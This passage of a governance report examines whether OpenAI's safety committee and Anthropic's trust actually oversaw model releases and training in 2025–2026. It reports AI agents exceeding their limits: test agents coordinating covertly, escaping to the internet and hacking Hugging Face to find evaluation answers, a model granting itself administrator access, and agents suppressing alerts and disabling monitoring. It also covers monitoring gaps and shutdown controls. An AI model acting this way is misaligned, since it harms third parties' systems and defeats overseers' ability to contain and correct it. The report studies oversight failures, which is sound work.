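The agreements leave the state free to use other laws, and California has done so. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and later served OpenAI with a subpoena. On November 16 he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not the memorandum or charity law.

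These laws are easier for the state to use because they apply to OpenAI Group directly, and Bonta does not have to prove that a director considered profits or that the safety committee failed in its duty. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

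The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In the memorandum, OpenAI had agreed to meet regularly with the attorney general's office and to provide "timely information about its operations". If the accusation is accurate, the state did not get the information it wanted about the incidents despite this promise. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to share information.

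## The safety committee's first uses of its powers, November 2025 to June 2026

A few days after the restructuring closed, Zico Kolter told the Associated Press that his four-member committee was concerned not only with existential dangers but also with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that widely used AI systems raise (Fortune, 2025). Its job would include dealing with a chatbot whose poor design harmed people's mental health as much as a model that could help someone build a weapon.

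Kolter gave a fuller account under oath on May 12, 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models," according to Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial live for The Verge. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, adds that the committee had often asked for information or more data before a final review, and that these requests had also delayed models. Kolter said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

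The restructuring agreements leave open whether OpenAI Group must wait for the committee's approval or may go ahead unless the committee stops it. His testimony suggests that, for at least some models, management treated the committee's review as a required step before release, since a request for more data delays a model only if the company holds it until the committee has its answer. The informal delays may well matter more than the two formal ones, because they were apparently more common and the committee did not have to declare a model unsafe to obtain them.

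The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Management may accept the committee's authority, but the delays may also have been short and inexpensive, or the members may have asked only for what they expected management to accept. Kolter spoke of requests, and a company that grants a request for two more weeks of testing might still resist an order that would cost it a billion dollars. Kolter also runs the committee, so he had some interest in describing it as effective.

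### Which models, and when

In the quotes published by Not For Private Gain and The Verge, Kolter does not name the two models or give dates. The committee had been able to delay launches since September 2024, as Peters reported in The Verge at the time, so the formal requests could have come at any point in the 20 months before Kolter testified. About 13 of those months were before the restructuring.

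The dates of the two requests matter because the committee's legal position changed in October 2025. If both requests came before then, they show how the old nonprofit's committee used a power it shared with the full board, and are not evidence of how the new approval contract works. Not For Private Gain cites the testimony when it rates OpenAI as compliant with the term that lets the committee halt releases. That rating is reasonable, since the term only requires that the committee have the power. The quoted testimony does not show whether the committee has formally used that power since the restructuring.

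Outsiders cannot work out the answer from OpenAI's release schedule either, because companies delay models for many reasons. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The report appeared six weeks after Kolter's testimony, so this was presumably not one of his two requests. If the government's role had stayed secret, an observer might have credited the committee with the slow release.

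The public also does not know why the committee wanted the two delays, how long they lasted, or what OpenAI changed as a result. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose when and how the committee delayed models or required safeguards. There is a fair argument for keeping some of this confidential, since details of a model's flaws could help people exploit them. That argument is much weaker for the dates of the requests or the names of models that have long been on sale.

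### Taylor's description of the nonprofit

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, testified at the same trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He described OpenAI Group as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety," and said the nonprofit was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization."

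Not For Private Gain calls this answer a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as the company's overseer. The restructuring agreements require the Foundation to oversee safety as well as give money away, but Taylor's description left out safety oversight. If the Foundation had to overrule the company on safety, Taylor would be chairing the boards of both.

A narrower reading is that Taylor took the question to be about research staff, whom the company does employ. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, in teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, apply the Preparedness Framework, and train models to act in line with human values. Not For Private Gain itself accepts that OpenAI did not design the nonprofit to do safety research. A witness could describe this division of labor accurately without mentioning the committee, and one answer in court is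 weak evidence of what a whole board believes.

The Foundation's hiring gives the critics better evidence than Taylor's choice of words. Kolter confirmed that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial. In March the Foundation announced two appointments, both on its charitable side. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, would lead its work on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced grantmaker, would lead life sciences.

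Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman why the nonprofit had gone so long without full-time employees. Altman replied that most of its funding was in equity, which it could not easily sell, and that it "didn't have access to assets and the ability to make grants until very recently," the Daily Journal reported. This explains why the Foundation had no staff to make grants, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of oversight staff, at least after October 2025, because the agreements entitle the Foundation to free help from OpenAI Group's employees. Unless the Foundation had used that right without announcing it, four part-time directors were relying on what some 200 employees of the company chose to show them.

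### What the verdict decided

Musk wanted the court to undo much of the restructuring. He asked for OpenAI to become a nonprofit again, for Altman and Brockman to lose their board seats, and for more than $130 billion to go to the nonprofit arm (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers divided the trial into two phases. In the first, a jury considered whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had helped with the breach. The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge said she would very likely follow it. She would decide any remedies herself in the second phase.

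On May 18 the jury sided with OpenAI. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The judge therefore had no remedies to impose, and the Foundation kept the same shares, votes and committee.

The verdict did not settle whether the Foundation controls OpenAI in practice. Molo had told the jury that the Foundation was only nominally in charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. But the case was about a trust that Musk said he had created by donating $38 million in OpenAI's early years, and the jurors could decide it without judging how well the safety committee works. Gonzalez Rogers had also tried to keep the wider subject of AI safety out of her courtroom, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence,"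 according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

The trial mattered to the question of control mainly because it put Kolter, Taylor and Altman under oath. It also removed an immediate threat to OpenAI's plans for a stock-market listing. Three days after the verdict, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company, by then valued at $852 billion, was still on track for one of the largest listings in history.

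### GPT-5.3-Codex

The committee's part in three other decisions from the first half of 2026 is less clear. The earliest was the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI said that as a precaution it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability. This was the first launch it had put in that category.

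Within days, a watchdog group claimed that the release violated California's new AI safety law, SB 53. OpenAI disputed the claim, according to the title of a Fortune article that Not For Private Gain cites. The law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and a developer can violate it by breaking its own published safety framework, including commitments that the law did not require it to make. Not For Private Gain gives the dispute as a reason to question whether OpenAI followed the Preparedness Framework, but attributes the claim to others without endorsing it.

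Not For Private Gain does not name the person who approved the release of GPT-5.3-Codex or say whether Kolter's committee reviewed the model. The committee could have asked for more safeguards even if OpenAI was right about the law. It may have done so, since the model came out three months before Kolter testified and could be one of those whose release his committee delayed.

A $1 million fine is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Delaying a major product by a few weeks could easily cost it far more, so the committee can put much more pressure on management to follow the framework than the state can under SB 53.

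### The Pentagon contract

On February 27, Fortune reported that OpenAI had reached a deal with the Pentagon. The deal came hours after both President Trump's order to end Anthropic's contracts and an OpenAI staff meeting.

If the contract counted as a safety and security matter, OpenAI Group's directors had to ignore the revenue and the commercial appeal of replacing a competitor, and the committee's approval right applied. There is no public definition of a safety and security matter, so management may have decided for itself that the committee had no role.

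Only hours passed between Trump's order and the deal, so part-time directors could hardly have studied how the military might use OpenAI's models, and which safeguards would apply, unless management had involved them during the negotiations. Not For Private Gain was still asking about the committee's role in September 2026. It reported no answer from the company and did not identify who had approved the deal.

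### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to comply with SB 53, on May 28, 2026. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and points to four differences.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, according to Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reach critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
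| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Determines the threats to consider, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether safeguards are sufficient | No such responsibility |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

The differences matter legally because OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework. If that is now the only framework that counts under the law, OpenAI could abandon the additional promises in the Preparedness Framework without risking a fine. Not For Private Gain concludes that there is "serious doubt" about OpenAI's commitment to those promises.

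The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. Any company has reason to promise only the legal minimum when the state can punish it for breaking the promise, even if it intends to follow a stricter policy of its own. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework remained in effect. However, OpenAI had committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and updating it if necessary, and it still had not revised the text to reflect the restructuring.

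Adopting a new safety framework seems to fall within the committee's authority to oversee OpenAI's "safety and security processes and practices." Not For Private Gain does not say whether the committee reviewed this framework or who at OpenAI approved it. The committee's members could also insist that management keep the stricter promises, regardless of what SB 53 requires. The promise to cover internal models became urgent first, because OpenAI had not yet released the models that attacked Hugging Face in July.

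## The Hugging Face incident and the training pauses at OpenAI, July to December 2026

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets online. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so the Safety and Security Committee could not have prevented the attack by halting a release. It would have needed information about OpenAI's training and internal testing, and authority over both. The restructuring agreements are least clear about the committee's powers in this area.

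### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI had evidence of trouble two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a message for other agents on May 12, during a training run in which OpenAI intended them to work separately. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet without authorization. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behavior in late May, but nobody recognized how serious they were.

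Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4, the agents' heavy activity crashed an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day and repaired the service. The company resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages again.

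OpenAI attributes this partly to poor internal communication. The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the agents' message board, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. They repaired a damaged service without realizing that the agents had been working together.

It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about any of this. OpenAI's chronology of the incident has 16 entries, from May 12 to July 19, and none records a briefing to the committee or a decision by it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee's members knew that agents had escaped their test environments before. The members are unlikely to have known all the facts, since the people running the response did not. The chair's access to OpenAI Group's board would have helped only if the warnings had reached the board.

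The decision to resume testing on July 7 was probably the best opportunity to prevent the attack. A committee that knew about the messages and the internet access could have asked management to wait until someone had explained them. It would not have needed clear legal power to halt testing, because Kolter had testified in May that management did not resist the committee's requests.

The committee may also have been losing some of its best sources of information. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced days before the attack that he was leaving. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, the company also dissolved its Preparedness team shortly beforehand.

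### The attack and OpenAI's late discovery

The agents had a very difficult set of hacking exercises to complete, and they tried to cheat by looking for the answers on Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, and some 700 took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories.

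Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced its models' role on July 21. OpenAI (2026) said in that announcement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This is compatible with the later chronology, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and about a week after the break-in.

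OpenAI had tools that might have caught the agents sooner. It uses other AI models to read its models' written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, but it has acknowledged that these monitors were not running on the evaluations involved. The company did not know until July 20 that its own models were responsible, so the committee had no chance to intervene during the attack, whatever its legal powers.

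### The committee's role in the review

Evidence of the committee's involvement is better after July 21. OpenAI said it was accepting slower research to impose strict controls on its research infrastructure, and was "regularly briefing" the committee on the controls and their effects. It also said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from" the committee. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that a spokesperson repeated the point about oversight three days later. On July 28 OpenAI added that it would take the completed review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

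These statements suggest that management accepts the committee's interest in internal testing as well as releases. They don't establish whether the committee chose the controls, asked for stricter ones or had to agree before the company lifted them, since a committee can receive regular briefings without taking part in decisions.

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, published an independent investigation of the models' behavior. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's account of what the models had done. By OpenAI's description, neither assignment covered what managers had told the board or the committee. After Altman's dismissal in 2023, by contrast, the new board hired a law firm to question directors and staff about their own conduct. This time the committee was overseeing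 the review, although there was good reason to examine the committee's own work as part of it.

On July 21, the day it disclosed the incident, OpenAI also added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, both financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors now sat on both boards, and Kolter remained the only exception.

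### The August training pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research settings where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then gradually resumed this work. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from rewards for succeeding at them. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

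The company gave two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," though the incident had made them more urgent. Fortune adds that the framework already committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at the Critical level. To that extent, management was following its own policy.

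OpenAI did not mention the committee in the August 18 post. The committee's members may have asked for the pause, approved it, or only learned of it. OpenAI had publicized the committee's oversight in July, so the omission slightly favors the view that management made the decision itself. This evidence is weak, however, because a company may also prefer to take the credit for a cautious decision.

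OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If an alert signals a possible violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's management thus accepted substantial expense and delays for safety without any publicly known pressure from its owner. It also had business reasons, since customers might well hesitate to buy agents from a company that could not contain them.

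### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, a designation no earlier OpenAI model had received. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company said that Astra needed stronger safeguards, and on September 3 it began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organizations.

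OpenAI says Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model from the same family gave itself administrator access in a separate test, using material earlier agents had left behind. The committee therefore had grounds to examine Astra's behavior as well as its potential for misuse by criminals.

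The Preparedness Framework gave the committee little to measure Astra against. OpenAI had left out the safeguards for Critical models on the understanding that it would add them before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when it designated Astra. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising its protections "at the moment of need." The coalition credits OpenAI with announcing in August that it would revise the framework, but objects that the revision followed a serious incident when it should have come first. The committee could still use its own judgment, but without a written standard its members could not point to a rule that management had broken.

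Since the restructuring, Astra's release has been the clearest test of the committee's power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain discusses the Astra decisions at length but identifies none made by the committee, and it asks OpenAI to disclose when the committee has required safeguards or delays. It also repeats a rumor that Astra uses a technique that makes the model cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. If the rumor is true, the committee should have had a say in that trade-off long before the release.

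### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee on September 9, six days after the release began.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he believes that AI systems may soon be able to automate AI research, which could accelerate progress so much that people permanently lose control of the results. He estimates the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stresses that these figures are subjective. He does not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion."

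Christiano also wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behavior and results they can verify. His list of what developers can do includes slowing development when necessary, so at least one of the committee's roughly five members was on record as willing to accept delays.

The appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, nearly seven weeks before the late-October deadline. He also became a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group's board meetings, so two members of the committee could now observe those meetings.

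His arrival had less effect on the overlap between the boards. *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 Foundation directors, and all but Christiano and Kolter also sit on the company's board. That is nine of 11, or 82%, compared with seven of eight, or 88%, when the restructuring closed.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, in another containment failure, a research model in training gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, citing a statement OpenAI published in November. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* in The Insider, a Russian news site. The Insider calls the pause OpenAI's second in three months.

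OpenAI handled this failure better than the one in July. It says its own monitoring system caught the model, whereas it connected its agents to the July break-in only after the victim went public. Neither news account mentions the committee, which Christiano had joined 11 days before the failure.

In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. The committee's power to halt a release exists for decisions like this, but management might have reached the same conclusion from the company's own tests without any committee.

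OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, confirms that the company held the model back. Under the document, the committee "may" oversee the company's risk determinations. That wording lets the committee choose when to get involved, which suits part-time directors, but it does not require management to wait for them.

By then OpenAI had begun building a process to make training easier to oversee. Its September 28 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aim is eventually to produce full safety cases, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI also set up a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's work within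 35 seconds, and it requires an approved safety justification for any research task in which a model acts as an agent.

The committee could use these arrangements to influence training, for example by setting the standard for safety cases or requiring that it approve the largest runs. The published descriptions of Control Room explain how staff or an automated monitor can stop a model, but they mention no role for the committee in approving the justifications.

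### Two assessments of the first year

The Not For Private Gain coalition assessed OpenAI's compliance with the restructuring agreements in early September, before Christiano's appointment. It rated the company compliant with five of 20 terms and presumably compliant with another eight, often because the coalition had no public evidence either way. It rated OpenAI less favorably on the terms most relevant to safety control.

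| Term of the agreements | Not For Private Gain's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face incident and others cast doubt on the company's priorities |
| OpenAI Group gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff for overseeing the company |
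| Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Many have business ties to OpenAI or its market |
| The committee has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | The committee exists, but the contract is unpublished |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | OpenAI had not yet named one |
| OpenAI Group publishes an annual report on its mission | To be determined | No report had appeared |

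The evidence for the first of these ratings is weak. The incident shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but not that directors broke the rule, which forbids them to weigh stockholders' profits. If the directors never heard about the warnings, they could not have weighed profits in responding to them. Showing a breach would require evidence that directors knew of the danger and let commercial interests influence their response.

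The criticism of the committee's resources is stronger. Not For Private Gain reported no known staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation also had no chief executive.

*OpenAI Report Card* appeared around the first anniversary of the agreements. It was probably written by EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups. It cites a letter its authors sent to Attorney General Bonta in May, and Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced such a letter, in which the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent." It calls Christiano's appointment a last-minute step that looked like public relations.

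The timing of the appointment suggests that OpenAI was responding to public alarm, but a company interested only in appearances could have chosen someone less likely to demand a slowdown.

The report card's evidence on conflicts of interest is more relevant to the committee. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, an AI chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. D'Angelo has been a member of the safety committee, and Not For Private Gain notes that his company Quora is also a major OpenAI customer. A long halt to training or releases could reduce the value of such interests. The agreements do not bar the committee's ordinary members from having business ties to OpenAI.

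OpenAI has publicly responded to criticism of its safety record mainly by describing its own work. In November its spokesperson Drew Pusateri listed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions or from the company's goals (Associated Press). This work is relevant to whether OpenAI has become safer, but it does not address the complaint that the committee has no staff of its own.

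### Outside assessors

The company took one step that could give the committee better information. On November 16 it announced that staff from four AI safety and research organizations would work with it as "embedded assessors," according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems.

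The actual access was much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This would probably discourage an employee who wanted to report that managers had ignored a warning.

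OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The committee would benefit most from the program if the assessors reported directly to it, because it would then have technical experts who do not work for Altman. The announcement presented the assessors mainly as a way to show the public more clearly how AI companies manage risk.

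### The mission report and the attorneys general

OpenAI Group's first annual report on its progress toward the mission was due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain had found none by early September, and the OpenAI Foundation's home page listed none among its recent items at the start of October. It is unclear whether one has appeared since. The published terms do not require the report to discuss the committee, so the company can satisfy the requirement with a report about medical grants and new products.

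Not For Private Gain wants the report to say what the committee knew about the events leading to the Hugging Face attack, how it learned of them and what it did in response. It also asks for figures on the committee's money and staff, so that outsiders can track them from year to year. OpenAI could provide most of this information without revealing anything useful to hackers.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, seeking answers about the attack. In a statement about the lawsuit, he called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

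Pusateri objected that the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organizations' systems during tests in 2026. But Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's case was the most serious, because only OpenAI's agents cooperated on a large scale and only OpenAI had noticed the problem early and then failed to fix it properly.

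The remedies Bonta seeks would apparently not change the restructuring or the committee. But if the case goes forward, his lawyers may be able to demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath. That could reveal what the committee knew in June and July, much as Musk's lawsuit revealed the committee's two requests for delay.

Other states have acted too. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Unlike most states, Delaware has an agreement with OpenAI to enforce, and its attorney general could ask the Foundation directly whether the committee did its job. News reports of California's lawsuit mention no such step by Delaware.

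## What Anthropic's trust did and did not do in 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's trust had elected two of the company's five directors, one fewer than it was entitled to. During the year, it visibly used only its power to choose people. Anthropic's management meanwhile dropped a central safety pledge, withheld a powerful model from the public, fell out with the Pentagon over military uses of its technology, and paused part of its training after its models broke into other organizations' systems. The trustees had reason to care about all of these decisions, but the public knows very little about what part they played.

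### A majority that lasted five weeks

Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft who also worked in the first Trump White House, joined the board in February. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had elected him. loops infers that the trust did, but only by elimination, because other electors account for the remaining seats. On April 14 Anthropic announced that the trust had chosen Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. If loops is right about Liddell, Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust four of seven directors, its first majority, 17 months after it gained the right to one.

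The majority ended on May 22, when Jay Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders: chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the certificate in force that autumn, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. If the board had split between the two groups, Dario Amodei could therefore have decided the outcome, even if the vote was about releasing a model he wanted to release.

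The trust could have restored its majority by electing one person, but it had not done so by October 7, when loops urged it to fill the seat. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), published three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, explains the rules for the seventh seat but does not name anyone holding it.

The delay weakened the trust's control over the seventh board seat. In June, before the listing, the trust could have filled it on its own. Ortutay reports that the director now also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

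| Date in 2026 | Change | Directors elected by the trust | Trustees in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins the trust; Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson leave | 2 of 5 | 3 |
| February | Liddell joins the board | 3 of 6, if the trust elected him | 3 |
| April 14 | Narasimhan joins the board | 4 of 7 | 3 |
| May 22 | Kreps leaves the board | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| July | Ben Bernanke joins the trust | 3 of 6 | 4 |
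| August | Cuéllar leaves the trust to work for Anthropic | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| October 21 | Anthropic announces that Christopher Stubbs has joined the trust | 3 of 6 | 4 |

All the directors the trust has chosen built their reputations running large businesses. Narasimhan's background is the closest to safety work, as he is a physician who worked on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis programs early in his career. In Asia Today's *클로드 개발사 앤트로픽, 제약사 노바티스 CEO 이사 선임…AI·건강 시너지*, a South Korean news report, Daniela Amodei credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. He is used to proving that a product is safe before selling it, which drug companies do because a regulator can refuse them permission to sell. No US regulator has that power over AI models, so at Anthropic, Narasimhan and his colleagues would have to insist on the evidence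 themselves.

### New trustees, and one who joined the company

Neil Buddy Shah, who still chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. At the start of 2026, the other trustees were Bahl, Robinson and Richard Fontaine, who joined in 2025 and runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.

Anthropic (2026) announced on January 21 that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms and that Cuéllar had joined the trust. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and planned to leave in July for two posts at Stanford University. He had also co-led California's working group on frontier AI models.

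Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, which reduced the number of trustees to three. Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined in July. Anthropic planned at the time to add a fifth trustee, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, took one of the two open seats in October. The other was still vacant when he joined, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

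Cuéllar's move weakens the trust's claim to independence. A trustee who might want a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid antagonizing its leaders, however little stock the trustee owns. No public evidence shows that this affected Cuéllar's conduct, and an executive who has spent seven months considering the company from the public's side may serve the mission well. But Cuéllar started his new job in the same month he left the trust, so if the trust agreement imposes a waiting period, it must be very short. A waiting period of a year or two would make such a job a much weaker inducement.

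The trustees' pay is a smaller worry. Trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and no shares, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). The pay could make some of them anxious to keep their seats, but their fellow trustees, not Anthropic's managers, decide whether to reelect them.

### How much the trustees know about AI

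In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic used much the same list in its October 2026 prospectus. By then the trust had a health executive, a national security analyst, an economist and a physicist, but nobody who had made a career in AI safety research. The last trustee who had was Paul Christiano, who resigned in April 2024. Robinson, who left in January, was not an AI safety researcher but led the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

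A critic could fairly call the trust a general governance body, whose members would suit the board of a large university or foundation. Suppose Anthropic's managers told the trustees that the company's monitoring would reliably catch a model trying to deceive its users. A specialist would know to ask whether the model could tell when it was being tested, and whether staff had trained it on the same signals the monitor relied on. Trustees without that background might not ask, and would have to rely on management to mention the problem. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee is better equipped in this respect, since both Zico Kolter and Christiano work on AI safety.

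There is also a good case for the trustees' kind of experience. Their main task is to choose directors and judge whether a company's leaders deserve confidence, and a technical researcher may never have done either. Fontaine can assess threats from foreign governments, which Anthropic named in 2023 as one of the trust's concerns. Bernanke had to make unpopular decisions with poor information when he led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis.

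Stubbs comes closest to filling the technical gap. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which few physicists had expected, and Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence against the prevailing view. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology, so he has experience evaluating technical claims outside his own field. He could probably recognize a weak argument for a model's safety, though he might need a specialist to explain which test was missing.

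The trust could have both kinds of expertise by offering the vacant fifth seat to an AI safety researcher, or by electing one to Anthropic's board, where that person would also have a vote.

### What the trustees may do about a safety decision

When Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic described it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Its known formal powers are still to elect directors and receive advance notice of a few major actions. A person familiar with the matter told Weinberg and Pau that the trustees also often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety.

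A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), credits the trust with more power, saying it can block important company decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. This could refer to a consent right in an unpublished agreement or to what the trust can do through a board majority. The second reading matches how loops understands the purpose of the advance notice.

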